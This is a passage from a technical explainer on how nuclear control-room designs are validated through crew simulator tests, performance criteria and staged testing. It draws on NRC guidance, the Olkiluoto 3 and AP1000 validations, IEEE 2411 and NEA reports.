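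Crew tests can miss problems that verification catches. A few crews working through a limited set of scenarios may never use a mislabeled valve control, or may use it and guess correctly. An applicant that skipped the verification checklists because its crews performed well would leave everything outside the tested sample unchecked.

### The testers, the simulator and the crews

The people who run the validation may work for the same company as the designers, but they must never have belonged to the design team or had any part in the design except testing it. The NRC is concerned about testers who expect the design to succeed, because they may unintentionally give a crew small cues or score a borderline performance more kindly than an outsider would. Testers receive training on these biases and follow written instructions for briefing crews and for stepping in when the simulator malfunctions.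 A different person or group checks the data analysis afterward.

This independence is limited because the company seeking the license still pays for and runs the test. NRC staff can observe the trials and review the method in advance. An applicant that submits its plan before testing has to include the complete scenarios, the performance measures and the criteria for passing, which the next section covers. The NRC refuses submissions that only promise to work out the details later. That makes it harder for a company to choose its criteria after seeing how the crews did.

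The simulator has to reproduce the whole interface, including parts that the scenarios do not use, because neighboring displays affect how people find the one they need. It should match the design in appearance, layout and function, and the control room's lighting, temperature, humidity and noise, including noise from the air-handling units. A model of the plant must produce realistic readings with the same delays as the real plant. A simulator that meets the American Nuclear Society's standard for operator training is one acceptable choice. The applicant checks the simulator against these requirements before the tests begin.

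When an important action outside the control room requires quick, precise work at a complicated panel, the applicant should consider building a mockup or simulator of that panel too. If the work is in a radioactive area, the scenario has to allow time for putting on protective clothing and getting through access control.

The crews should be licensed operators like those who will run the plant, not training staff or engineers. As a group, they should resemble the plant's operators in license type, experience and age. The applicant considers minimum, normal and maximum shift sizes. The minimum crew is the obvious concern, but a large crew can also have problems, for example when several people need the same screen.

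Members of the design organization may not take part, and neither may crews known to be especially good or experienced, or people who took part in earlier evaluations of the design. The last exclusion shrinks the pool of eligible operators with each early trial, and with the small pilot study that the NRC expects beforehand to find faults in the test itself. An owner with a single plant has few licensed operators and needs most of them to run the reactor.

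Participants receive much the same training as the plant's own operators until their performance stops changing from one trial to the next. Otherwise the test would measure how quickly people learn the new interface. They may not practice the test scenarios. Each crew then gets a similar mix of scenarios, in an order that varies between crews so that the easy ones do not always come first. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random. Random assignment evens out differences only when there are many crews. With three or four, one crew could easily get all the hard scenarios.

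Some biases remain despite all this. Operators may want the new control room approved, may try to give the testers the results they seem to want, or may concentrate harder because someone is watching. Simulator tests also lack the financial pressure of a real plant, where operators deciding how long to wait before acting know that an unnecessary shutdown is costly. The NRC gives the absence of this conflict between production and safety as an example of a limitation that applicants should document when they report their conclusions.

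*Development of a Tool Kit for Integrated System Validation*, a conference paper that proposes software to collect and process the data, reports that analysts often find the NRC's criteria too general to apply with confidence in real cases, and that much of the work is tedious and repetitive. Software can help with the tedious work, but the criteria are harder to make specific because they have to cover both a new reactor and the replacement of a few panels.

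Limerick's preliminary crew test shows which of these conditions are difficult to meet early in a project. In February 2023, a crew of the minimum size worked through nine scenarios with little preparation while NRC staff watched. They used a simulator made of large touchscreens at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center. According to the NRC, the crew completed all the important human actions within the required times. The staff also saw work move into the control room. One job that used to require calling a colleague to act elsewhere in the plant, and could take hours, took an operator a few minutes at a screen.

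The simulator ran on the same physical model as the one Limerick uses for training, and it showed the new touchscreens in their correct positions beside the older controls that will remain. However, it was not certified to the training standard, and some of the new automation did not work yet. Hunton and colleagues explain that operators found the right on-screen control and said aloud what they were doing, and simulator staff then changed the plant model to imitate the automation. This slowed the crew down, so the measured times are if anything too long, which strengthens the result on timing. The trial offers much weaker evidence about how well crews supervise the automation, because operators were watching people imitate a system that worked as intended. Real automation has its own delays and can fail in ways that nobody acts out.

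The trial was also less independent than a final validation needs to be. Idaho National Laboratory had helped to design the displays and the control-room layout, and its staff then wrote the report on the test. The validation team included plant staff from an earlier round of evaluation, and one of its two new members was a senior manager of the modernization project. These arrangements are acceptable for a trial meant to improve a design in progress, but under NUREG-0711 they would not be acceptable for the final test. The NRC approved the upgrade before that test, on the finished displays and procedures, had taken place.

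### Changing a control room that already exists

Owners of running plants do not need a crew test for every change. The NRC expects one when a modification may change what operators do, make their tasks faster, more complex or more demanding, or affect the existing interface and procedures in ways that could make performance worse. An owner can leave out the test when the change to people's tasks is so small that it should have little or no effect on workload or the chance of error. (A later section covers the lighter tests that suit lower-risk changes.)

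The appearance of the control room is a poor guide to which case applies. A new meter of the same type, in the same place as the old one, would probably need no test. New emergency pumps might, even if no switch or screen changes. In the earlier sump example, pumps that drew the tank's 120,000 gallons at 8,000 a minute instead of 6,000 would cut the crew's time from 20 minutes to

120,000 ÷ 8,000 = 15 minutes

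for the same job at the same panel.

When a test is necessary, the scenarios can concentrate on tasks that the modification affects, and should include cases where old habits could mislead operators. Suppose the switch for pump A has been on the left and pump B's on the right for 20 years, and the new screen reverses them. Operators will learn the new arrangement within days and use it correctly on quiet shifts, but in an emergency some will still reach left for pump A. A scenario that requires pump A in a hurry would expose this error, but a calm walkthrough probably would not.

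The applicant should also find out how operators used the old equipment in practice, including in ways its designers never intended. For example, an operator may have judged how fast a tank was draining by watching the needle move on a gauge meant only to show the level. A digital number would be more precise but would take that information away. The NRC treats the loss of such a use as a discrepancy, even if the new system meets its written specification.

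The way changes are installed also creates problems. Plants make large changes during outages, the planned shutdowns for refueling and maintenance, and owners can spread the work in several ways.

| How the owner installs the change | Main attraction | What can go wrong for operators |
|---|---|---|
| Many small changes over time | Little disruption to the plant | The control room fills up with screens that work differently, and each change may come with too little training |
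| Everything in one outage | Operators never work in a half-finished control room | They face a very different way of working all at once |
| Large changes over several outages | Crews can learn on less critical systems first | One task may need old equipment for some steps and new equipment for others |
| New equipment in use, with the old kept as a backup | Familiar controls remain available in an emergency | The two may show different values, and colleagues may rely on different ones |
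| New equipment on the panel before it works | Crews get used to it early | Someone may try to use it without realizing that it is not connected |

Some evidence supports keeping the old controls as a precaution, since research has found that people often prefer familiar equipment under stress. But that preference can also divide a crew, with one operator reading the old gauge and another the new screen. If old and new controls stay permanently, the applicant has to show that operators can switch between them without performing worse. The applicant should also address the risk of two people sending conflicting commands to one pump, for instance by adding a switch that selects which set of controls is active.

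Owners sometimes disconnect old controls but leave them on the panel because removing them costs money. The crew test should then include situations in which the disconnected controls could block the view of something important or make the working ones harder to find. New equipment that does not work yet needs to be clearly marked as such.

Temporary arrangements deserve almost as much care as permanent ones, because a half-converted control room may stay in service for a full refueling cycle, typically 18 or 24 months. For each stage of the conversion, the applicant analyzes the tasks again, updates the estimates of human error, and provides procedures and training. People should not have to use a mix of old and new equipment for one important task. The NRC expects a crew test of the temporary arrangement only if the affected tasks have a large enough effect on risk. This is a reasonable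 way to save effort, but it depends on error estimates for a configuration that no crew has worked in.

### Ranking, fixing and rechecking discrepancies

Verification and crew tests on a large project can produce many discrepancies, and the applicant has to decide which ones matter. For each, it considers which tasks and plant systems are affected, how much they contribute to risk, and what errors might result.

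The applicant must correct any discrepancy that could reduce the plant's safety margin below an acceptable level. Signs of such a discrepancy include breaking an operating limit in the plant's license or failing a pass/fail criterion in the crew tests, and the applicant has to resolve these failures before accepting the design. It should also correct discrepancies with less severe potential effects on safety unless it can justify leaving them. It should list for correction any problems that could affect only the plant's output, its equipment or the operators' efficiency. It may accept the rest as they are if it records a reason, such as recent research, common practice or a study of the trade-offs.

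A slightly awkward menu, an unusual abbreviation and a slow display might each be tolerable, but together, on the screen for the sump switchover, they could make a crew late. The applicant should therefore assess the combined effect of all discrepancies that affect the same task or system. It should also check whether a cluster of discrepancies points to a wider problem. For example, several wrong labels on the remote shutdown panel suggest that someone applied the style guide carelessly there, and that the panel needs a fuller check.

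Fixes need checking too, normally with the method that found the problem. The applicant can recheck a corrected label against the guidelines. If the designers move the alarm that operators missed among 150 others to a fixed place at the top of the screen, only another crew test would show whether operators now notice it and whether the change has hidden something else they need. If the applicant makes many corrections, it may have to validate the final design again to confirm that their combined effect is acceptable. That probably means finding new crews, since the first ones will already have taken part in an evaluation.

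The applicant ranks the discrepancies itself, which is a weakness because it has a strong incentive to rank them as minor. This is especially true late in a project, when changing one screen means new software tests and training. Reviewers can check the recorded reasons, but a plausible reason is easy to write. At Limerick, Constellation preliminarily ranked the discrepancies from the observed trial as low in significance. The NRC staff, who had seen operators use the displays without serious difficulty, did not object. Constellation will track any remaining discrepancies in its corrective action program, which the plant uses to record and resolve all kinds of problems.

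### After the control room goes into service

Before startup, the applicant compares the finished interface, procedures and training with the design that passed the tests, and corrects or justifies any differences. It also evaluates features that the tests did not cover, such as displays added for equipment that only this plant has.

From the first loading of fuel, the owner runs a human performance monitoring program. The NRC wants enough evidence that operators have kept the skills they need, that later changes to the plant have not made performance worse, and that people can still carry out the important human actions in the required time. It does not ask owners to repeat the full validation periodically, and they can get most of this evidence from their operators' existing simulator training. Limerick's owner plans to build the monitoring into the plant's training and corrective action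 programs.

Suppose crews averaged nine minutes for the sump switchover during validation, and three years later they average 12 minutes in training. Every crew still finishes in time, so no single session looks alarming, but the trend shows that something has changed. The cause might be a revised procedure, an extra confirmation step in the software or the retirement of experienced operators. The owner has to find it and correct it before the time margin is gone. The more an action matters to safety, the more closely the owner should watch it.

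The NRC reviews the plan for this program but does not expect a report of its results, though its inspectors can examine them during routine visits. The program therefore depends heavily on how carefully owners review their own data. Their data could still miss a years-long decline in how quickly operators notice trouble on an ordinary night shift, because real emergencies are too rare to measure and operators come to training expecting something to go wrong.

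## What counts as passing a crew test

Before any crew enters the simulator, the applicant has to decide what the testers will record and which results will be good enough. Testers who record only whether the plant came through undamaged can miss a serious fault in the interface. In the invented night-shift scenario, where a stuck sensor keeps the low-level alarm silent, a crew might switch the pumps to the sump with a minute to spare, and so keep the fuel covered, because somebody happened to open the right page.

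### What testers measure

The NRC expects measures of the plant, the tasks people perform, and the people. Plant measures relate most directly to safety. For the sump scenario, they would include reactor water level, pump flow and the position of each valve, all of which the simulator can log continuously.

O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues explain in *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393, 1997), an NRC-sponsored study, why plant readings are not enough. Skilled operators can make up for a bad design, sometimes by working under a strain they could not sustain through a long emergency. When a plant reading goes wrong, it also does not show whether the crew misread the situation, skipped a step or had too much to do.

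For task measures, testers time the primary tasks, which are monitoring the plant, working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and doing it. They also time the secondary tasks that the interface creates, such as finding a page or rearranging a screen. They list beforehand what the crew should do, so that a missing step counts as an error of omission. They also record what the crew actually does, to catch errors the list would not include, such as opening the wrong valve.

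Situation awareness is how closely the operators' understanding of the plant matches its real condition, including what it is about to do. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed, testers freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask questions whose answers they can check. In the stuck-sensor scenario, for example, they might ask for the tank's level when it is really at 10 percent but the averaged reading on the main screen is 40 percent. An operator who answers "40" has been misled, whatever happens afterward. Testers use this technique instead of inferring awareness from performance because a crew can act correctly while misunderstanding the plant. They also avoid relying on operators' ratings of their own awareness, since people cannot rate what they do not know they have missed. A question about the tank may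 prompt operators to check it when the simulator restarts, but testers can reduce this problem by hiding the important questions among irrelevant ones.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on operators. Testers most often measure it by asking the operators. On the NASA Task Load Index, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their performance. Ratings disturb the crew very little, but those given after a long scenario may reflect its beginning and end more than its middle. Testers can instead give operators a small extra task and time how long they take to start it, or record heart rate, brain activity or blinking, which requires sensors that operators may dislike.

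The last group of measures covers physical fit, meaning whether people can see the displays and reach the controls. Design verification settles most of this beforehand. The crew test checks what shows up only in use, such as whether an operator can read the large shared display while working at a console.

The NRC looks for measures that capture what they are meant to capture, give the same result for the same behavior, detect differences that matter, do not disturb the crew and rest on things anyone could observe. No measure has all of these qualities. Freezing the simulator to question the crew produces answers that can be checked but interrupts their work, while workload ratings hardly interrupt anyone but are opinions.

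### Which results decide the outcome

The applicant labels each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic before the tests. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is validated, so the applicant must resolve any failure on them. Diagnostic measures help explain what happened, and the applicant can sometimes justify leaving a poor result unresolved. For the sump switchover, finishing before the tank runs empty would be a pass/fail measure. The time an operator spent paging between screens would be diagnostic, and could explain why the switch was late.

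NUREG-0711 lets the applicant decide which measures are pass/fail and which are only diagnostic. If workload is only diagnostic, a design can pass even if the crews finished every task on time but could not have continued for another hour. Reviewers can object when they see the test plan, but only if they notice that the label allows this.

Every measure also needs a criterion, meaning the result that counts as acceptable. Criteria come from four sources.

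| Source | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: a limit from engineering analysis | The crew completes the switchover before the tank runs empty, 20 minutes after the alarm | Any error in the analysis carries over into the criterion, and many measures have no such limit |
| Benchmark: results from one system already accepted as good enough | Operators rate their workload no higher than crews at an existing plant do in the same scenario | The older plant may have faults of its own, and its crews have to go through equivalent tests |
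| Norm: results from many earlier systems | Workload ratings fall in the usual range for control rooms that have worked well | It takes many comparable evaluations to establish the range, and few plants build new control rooms |
| Expert judgment | Specialists decide beforehand that no serious error may go uncorrected | Experts disagree, and may be lenient toward a design they know well |

A requirement is the best basis for a criterion where one exists, because engineers can calculate limits such as the time at which a tank runs dry. They cannot calculate the highest acceptable workload or the lowest acceptable situation awareness, so criteria for the human measures depend on the other three sources. In 1997 O'Hara and colleagues noted that in aerospace, repeated use had given workload scales an agreed meaning, and suggested that the nuclear industry establish norms jointly because a single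 designer could not. *Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization* (Boring, Joe and colleagues, 2015) reported that there were still no standard, predefined metrics for satisfactory operator interaction with a new system, especially early in design.

A benchmark is the natural choice for a plant replacing its own panels, but it favors the old equipment because operators may have used it for 20 years and the new screens for only a few weeks. Slightly worse performance on the screens may therefore be due more to lack of practice than to poor design, and equal performance probably means the screens are better.

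### The 2019 validation at Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3, in Finland, is a large pressurized-water reactor with a fully digital control room and a conventional backup panel. Leitner and Miller (2022) describe its final crew tests in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*. The plant's suppliers hired two German consultancies, where Leitner and Miller worked, to plan and run the tests independently.

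Six licensed crews took part. The team wrote four scenarios, ranging from normal operation to emergencies, and ran each one three times, with a different crew each time. The 12 trials ran one a day, and each was planned to last three to six hours. The scenarios included smoke in the control room, a failure of the electronic operating manual and telephone calls from the grid operator. A human-factors specialist and a simulator trainer watched each of the three operators.

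The team set success criteria in advance for task performance, errors, situation awareness, workload, communication and coordination. Every scenario required that the situation not escalate unexpectedly, that no major equipment be damaged, and that the crew not cause a significant delay. Each scenario also had three to five criteria of its own, and four to eight critical points at which the crew had to act as expected. No high-severity error could go undetected and uncorrected, but the team judged afterward whether the number of lesser uncorrected errors was acceptable. That is a weaker safeguard than a limit fixed in advance, although any fixed limit would have been somewhat arbitrary.

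Operators rated their workload on a tablet every 20 minutes while the simulation ran. Three times in each scenario, the team froze the simulator and sent the crew to another room to answer questions. One question listed six plant readings or other aspects of the process and asked which mattered for the next decision. Three were correct, so an operator picking three at random would get them all right one time in 20.

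Other questions worked less well. When the team asked operators about their next task, some gave a broad answer, such as raising the reactor's power, and others named a single valve. Both answers could be correct, but the team could not tell whether the operators shared the same understanding. Moving a freeze slightly earlier or later could also change the right answer. The team counted a crew as aware if at least one member understood the situation and could act on it. That rule makes sense for a crew that talks constantly, but it is too generous if the person who understands stays quiet.

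The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, used the results in deciding whether the plant was ready to load fuel. Leitner and Miller call their combination of methods very successful, apart from the trouble with situation awareness, but they are judging their own work. They published the method and the lessons without the scores, so outsiders cannot see how close the crews came to failing.

### From a simulator to a working plant

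Passing results matter only if they say something about the real control room. O'Hara and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that tests can refute a theory but never prove it. A design that passes has survived a serious attempt to show that it is inadequate. The step from there to the conclusion that crews will run the plant safely has four premises, and each corresponds to a kind of validity in their study:

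1. The simulator, crews and scenarios resemble the plant, its operators and the trouble they will face (system representation validity).
2. The measures and criteria capture what safe operation requires (performance representation validity).
3. The results come from the design and not from the way the testers ran the test (test design validity).
4. The results would hold up with other crews and on other days (statistical conclusion validity).

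All of these conditions must hold. A perfect score does not support validation if the test used the wrong measure or a simulator that behaves unlike the plant.

It is easier to argue that a simulator resembles the plant in its equipment than in its people and events. The operators who run the plant ten years later may have less experience than those who took the test. The finished plant may also differ from the tested design. A simulator test normally leaves out safety culture and management pressure, which affect how crews behave on a real shift.

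Criteria taken from an analysis of expected accidents can be wrong for accidents the designers did not foresee. Testers who had scored the Three Mile Island crew on keeping the pressurizer level within limits would have approved when the crew cut back the emergency pumps. One of the operators later testified that when an accident goes "beyond what the designers think might happen", the indications are insufficient and lead people to wrong inferences.

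Testers can give each crew a similar mix of scenarios so that the assignment doesn't distort the results. The effect of being tested is harder to remove, because crews expect something to break and know they can't hurt anyone. At Olkiluoto, one scenario used a telephone call to lead crews to evacuate the control room. Some wanted to leave very quickly and others did not want to leave at all, because they disagreed about how dangerous the situation was meant to be. Those trials are weak evidence of when a crew would abandon a real control room.

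### How much a few successful trials can show

The fourth premise is a matter of numbers. The calculation here is an illustration, not a method that the NRC prescribes. Suppose that every crew has the same unknown probability *p* of failing a scenario, and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* crews in a row succeed is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If half of all crews would fail, three crews could still succeed by luck, with a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight. To find how bad the design could plausibly be, look for the failure rate at which an unbroken run of successes would happen only 5 percent of the time:

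(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three successful trials alone cannot rule out a failure rate of 63 percent among crews, but that does not mean such a high rate is likely. The 12 trials at Olkiluoto would give a bound of 22 percent if every one succeeded. Even that is optimistic, because each scenario had only three trials and six crews supplied all 12, so the trials were not fully independent. At one trial a day, 299 trials would take more than a working year. They would also need 299 different crews to be independent, and a single plant has perhaps half a dozen.

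These bounds are far above the numbers in risk models. In the earlier example, analysts assumed that the crew fails to start the backup pumps one time in a hundred, and the chain of failures contributed one core-damage accident per million reactor-years. If the only evidence were three clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as 63 percent, and the contribution would be

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.63 = 0.000063,

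or 63 per million. The NRC wants crew tests to validate the risk model's assumptions about important human actions. A handful of trials can check the reasoning behind an estimate, such as whether crews diagnose the problem in the way analysts expected and how much time they have left. It cannot confirm the estimate itself.

More trials would not fully solve the problem, because a test can also reject a good design. If no failures are allowed, a design on which one crew in a thousand fails would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. O'Hara and colleagues treat rejecting a good design as less serious than accepting a bad one, and they put the burden of proof on the applicant. Testers assume that performance is unacceptable until the results show otherwise.

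O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, give a good reason to assume that a design is unacceptable until shown otherwise. If testers assumed the opposite, a small and careless test would be the easiest to pass, because it would rarely detect a problem. They concede that rigorous statistical analysis is hard because testers need many different scenarios, which leaves few trials under the same conditions. Averages can also mislead, since crews may reach the same safe result in different ways. For example, an operator may deliberately change the reactor's power faster than prescribed to avoid a shutdown.

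### What makes up for the small sample

O'Hara and Wachtel recommend statistical tests where the data allow them. Where they don't, testers compare the variation between crews with the margin left before the limit, which uses more information than counting successes. The three invented crews completed the switchover in 8, 9 and 13 minutes, with 20 minutes available. A standard formula for small samples, which assumes that crew times follow a bell curve, gives about a 4 percent chance that the next crew would need more than 20 minutes. This prediction is not directly comparable with the 63 percent, which is an upper bound. If the three crews had taken 17, 18 and 19 minutes, all would still have passed, but their small margins would be a concern.

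The bell curve is the weak part of that calculation because, although it may describe crews who understand the problem and work at different speeds, it does not describe a crew that settles on the wrong diagnosis and takes an hour. The NRC asks applicants to allow a margin of error because performance may vary more in the real plant than in the tests, but it does not say how large the margin should be.

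Defenders of small validations can also point to agreement between measures. If a crew finished early, reported moderate workload and answered the questions about the plant correctly, it probably did not succeed by a narrow margin. The NRC expects applicants to check that related measures agree and to find the reason when they do not. This check protects well against a poor measure, but it does not replace testing more crews, because all the measures in a trial come from the same people on the same day.

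Demanding scenarios are more useful because success in one suggests that a crew can also handle many easier ones. A crew that copes with a broken pipe, a failed sensor and a software fault together should manage the broken pipe alone. This reasoning assumes that difficulty is a single scale, which is only partly true. A slow leak on a quiet night is hard because it places few demands on the crew.

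Harder scenarios also make faults easier to find, which is what small tests do best. If a confusing display would trip up half of all crews, three trials have an 88 percent chance of revealing it. If it would trip up one crew in ten, three trials have only a 27 percent chance, and 12 trials have a 72 percent chance if the display matters in every scenario. A scenario that raises the proportion from one in ten to one in two therefore improves the chance of finding the fault more than three extra crews per scenario would.

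The remaining support comes from outside the simulator, through task analysis, verification, operating experience and the risk model. O'Hara and colleagues stress that the final safety judgment depends on agreement among all of these, and that crew tests are one part of it. These sources use different enough methods that one is likely to reveal some of the problems another misses. However, the risk model is less independent than it looks, because its human error probabilities come partly from simulator sessions and expert judgment. If analysts and test designers both overlook a particular misdiagnosis, neither the model nor the scenarios will include it.

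### How the AP1000 failed and was tested again

The AP1000 is a Westinghouse reactor with a digital control room, and two now operate at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their license required successful crew tests before operation. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2015-201* (2016) covers the first round of testing. Inspectors found that Westinghouse had followed its approved plan. The earlier verifications had found few discrepancies for the number of displays, controls and alarms involved, and the primary safety display, one of the panels that inspectors sampled, met every applicable guideline.

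The simulator had known problems when the crews began. One list contained 17 issues from testing the protection system's software, and the company had resolved nine of them by then. Inspectors accepted the company's view that the other eight either would make the scenarios harder or were unlikely to come up.

According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2017-202* (2018), crews missed the pass/fail criteria in at least one trial of several scenarios, including a routine plant startup. They also took too long over some of the human actions identified as important in the risk model. Inspectors concluded that the validation had served its purpose by finding these problems, but that it had not yet shown that operators could run the plant safely.

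Westinghouse changed, among other things, the displays and controls for the control rods and the way the alarm system ranks alarms. In February 2018 it reran the affected scenarios with crews who had trained on the changes but had not taken part in the first round. It also ran 18 bench tests of changes that the scenarios would not readily test, using an operator, a human-factors specialist and an independent checker. Inspectors watched five trials, in which two crews worked through three scenarios, and reviewed the results of the rest. All the repeated trials met their pass/fail criteria.

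Inspectors twice saw a crew ask the testers about a procedure before or during a trial. The testers kept the exchange short and revealed nothing, and the company then changed its practice to prevent such questions.

These failures are better evidence that crew tests are useful than a pass on the first attempt would have been. The interface had passed its checks against task needs and guidelines, but working crews still found problems serious enough to require a redesign. The criteria were also binding, since the company could not complete the license condition until it had dealt with the failures.

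Repeating a test creates a statistical problem because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose that 30 percent of crews would fail a certain scenario. The design then has a 34 percent chance of passing three trials in a row. If the company changes nothing and repeats all three trials after a failure, the chance of passing at least once in two attempts rises to 57 percent. A new set of successful trials is therefore convincing only if there is separate evidence that the company found and removed the cause of the first failure. At Westinghouse, inspectors looked for that evidence by examining the redesigned displays and the analysis behind them as well as the crews' results.

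## Testing in stages: IEEE 2411 and international guidance

Westinghouse learned from its final crew tests that it had to redesign the AP1000's rod displays and change how the alarm system ranked alarms. By then, each change meant retraining crews and repeating trials. Smaller tests earlier in the project might have found some of those faults when they were easier to fix. They could also have added to the evidence for the finished control room, since that evidence otherwise depends heavily on a few crews tested over a few days.

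### What IEEE 2411 covers

IEEE 2411 is a testing guide from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. IEEE approved the guide in November 2021 and published it in January 2022. According to IEEE (2022), it helps testers prepare, plan and conduct "performance-based validation" of a component, a subsystem or a whole system before it goes into service. In this kind of validation, people use the equipment while testers measure how well they do. The best-known example is the final crew test in NUREG-0711, but IEEE 2411 also covers smaller tests, such as a trial of one new alarm screen on its own.

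The guide is 38 pages long. It sets out general principles and acceptable ways to choose methods, plan tests and carry them out, in one stage or in several. IEEE expects designers, license applicants, plant owners, engineering firms and regulators to use it. A company that follows it also needs the erratum that IEEE has posted.

The guide took several years to write. *An overview of the IEEE human factors standard development activities* already listed the project in 2017, and described IEEE's nuclear human-factors standards as a hierarchy in which one top-level document defines the tasks and several lower ones expand on them. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, which hosted the Limerick trial, helped write IEEE 2411, according to the laboratory's *Protecting researcher safety one industry standard at a time* (2021). One of them, Jeffrey Joe, chairs the IEEE working group responsible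 for the guide.

### What "reasonable confidence" means

The guide is meant to help people establish "reasonable confidence" that staff can operate a system safely and effectively in the conditions expected over the facility's life. IEEE's description of the guide does not attach a number to that phrase, and the previous section's 95 percent bounds for a handful of crews show why a number would be awkward.

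Human-factors specialists had worried about this for years before the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, invited 28 experts to Charlotte, North Carolina, in February 2015. NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) records their discussion. One of the four questions put to the experts was whether ordinary statistical inference made sense for control rooms and, if not, what could replace it.

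They did not settle that question, but the analysis afterward split "reasonable confidence" into two parts. The first is what adds to confidence in a conclusion, such as representative scenarios, independent testers and criteria set by someone other than the designer. The second is how much confidence is enough to be reasonable, which is a judgment that depends on the stakes and on who is deciding. An owner might reasonably accept a new turbine display on evidence that would be far too thin for a protection system. NEA calls validation "a test of strength rather than a test of truth", which is close to the view that a design can only survive attempts to show that it is inadequate.

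The experts generally thought that tests early in a design could add to confidence, but they had no agreed definition of such tests. NEA then set up a nine-member task group to write one and asked 12 outside experts to criticize the draft. The 12 included Robert Fuld of Westinghouse, a past chair of the IEEE subcommittee that later produced IEEE 2411.

### How staged validation works

The result was NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019). It defines multi-stage validation as a series of validation activities, each with its own objective, method and result. Every activity has to produce information about whether the system can do its job in the setting where people will use it. Testers group the activities into stages so that later conclusions can build on earlier ones. The definition excludes running the same test three times or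 three different tests at once.

A stage usually covers a period when the design changes little. The table applies the four stages in NEA's illustration to the sump switchover discussed in earlier sections.

| Stage | What testers work with | A question about the sump switchover |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A mockup or a simple simulator | Can an operator tell what the automation is about to do, and stop it? |
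| Subsystem | One part of the interface, such as the alarms | Do operators notice the low-level alarm among 150 others? |
| Integrated system | Complete crews on a full simulator | Does the crew finish in time while it handles the rest of the accident? |
| Operation | The working plant and its training records | Do crews still finish in time three years later? |

The final crew test therefore remains, as the third stage. The fourth stage, which continues validation after startup, was controversial because some of the outside experts feared that nobody would be able to say when a control room had passed. The task group kept it because watching operators at work can test things that a simulator cannot, such as long stretches of uneventful operation.

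An early validation can look much like the tests that designers already run with operators. Those tests help the design team choose between options, such as two ways of moving between screens. A validation checks one design against criteria fixed beforehand, and the people who run it are somewhat independent of the designers. They describe any problems they find but leave the solutions to the design team, because otherwise they would later be judging their own work.

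NEA also distinguishes staged validation from staged installation. An owner who replaces panels over three outages operates the plant between them, so each configuration needs a validation that is enough on its own to justify restarting the reactor.

A staged program can last longer than a decade. In a 2006 paper that NEA summarizes, the designers of the APR1400, a large Korean reactor with a computerized control room, described a program that began in 1998 and was planned to end in 2010. The earliest tests were meant to find any "show stopper" and to compare the new control room with a conventional one. Seven numbered preliminary validations followed, one of them on issues the regulator had raised, and the last step was a final validation for the operating license. The designers said the early rounds gave them time to deal with problems in the new features. They were describing their own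 program, but the claim is plausible because the first rounds took place years before construction.

### What the early stages add

One argument for testing components early is that tests of a complete control room can miss a bad component. Operators who miss something on one display often pick it up from another display or from a colleague. This helps safety at the time but leaves the fault in the design.

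An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a badly arranged alarm list misleads an operator in 40 percent of trials, and that in the full control room the rest of the crew catches three out of four of these slips. Only 10 percent of full trials then go visibly wrong. The chance that three full trials reveal the fault is

1 − 0.9³ = 27 percent,

while the chance that three trials of the alarm list by itself reveal it is

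1 − 0.6³ = 78 percent.

The gap is smaller if testers in the full simulator also record every missed alarm, as the NRC's task measures encourage. But a busy scenario produces many small slips, and each is hard to trace to the display that caused it.

Early stages also allow more scenarios, because a trial of one subsystem needs fewer people and less equipment. Canadian engineers changing a plant's shutdown system first walked a group of operators through the changes on a static mockup, to find major operating problems well before the design was complete. They then ran trials on the full training simulator.

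Testing in stages also gives the testers practice. At Olkiluoto, trying the questions on an earlier version of the interface would have been an easy way to find out that the question about the operators' next task had several correct answers.

NEA hopes staged testing will make the final test lighter, because crews could focus on how the parts work together and spend less time on parts that earlier tests covered well. It admits that owners are unlikely to adopt the approach widely unless the savings pay for the extra tests, but it gives no figures to show that they do.

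### Can results from different stages add up?

Operators may do well in a test of an alarm screen that is later changed. The NEA's approach is to test the change again at a later stage unless the applicant shows that it makes no difference to performance or that the earlier test covered a harder case. Suppose operators found the low-level alarm among 150 others. That result still holds if the final design produces 120 alarms in the same accident, but the test has to be repeated if it produces 250.

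That rule is sensible when designers can measure the change on a scale such as the number of alarms. Most changes are harder to compare, and the people who decide that a change is harmless are usually the ones who would have to pay for a new test. Several changes that are harmless on their own can also add up to one that matters, just as small discrepancies can together make a crew late.

Using the same crews in several stages creates a separate problem, which NEA does not list among the challenges. Operators who take part in every stage learn the interface, which is fine, because the plant's own operators will know it too. But they also learn which failures the testers tend to simulate. By the final test they may be expecting a level sensor to fail, and they may feel loyal to displays they helped improve. NUREG-0711 therefore bars people who took part in earlier evaluations from the final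 crew test, but this leaves a staged program with fewer crews for that test. If a plant keeps all six of its crews for the final test and all succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 39 percent, by the formula in the previous section. If it uses four of them in earlier stages and the remaining two succeed, the bound is 78 percent.

Early stages can use retired operators, instructors or crews from a sister plant, since a mislabeled valve or a cluttered page would confuse them too. Testers can write new scenarios for each stage and keep the final test's scenarios secret. They should not count the same two crews tested at four stages as eight crews.

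The hardest objection is that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. Suppose operators succeed 95 percent of the time with the alarms, the displays, the controls and the procedure when testers try each of the four separately. If a slip with any one of them spoils the task, and the slips are independent, the success rate for the whole task is

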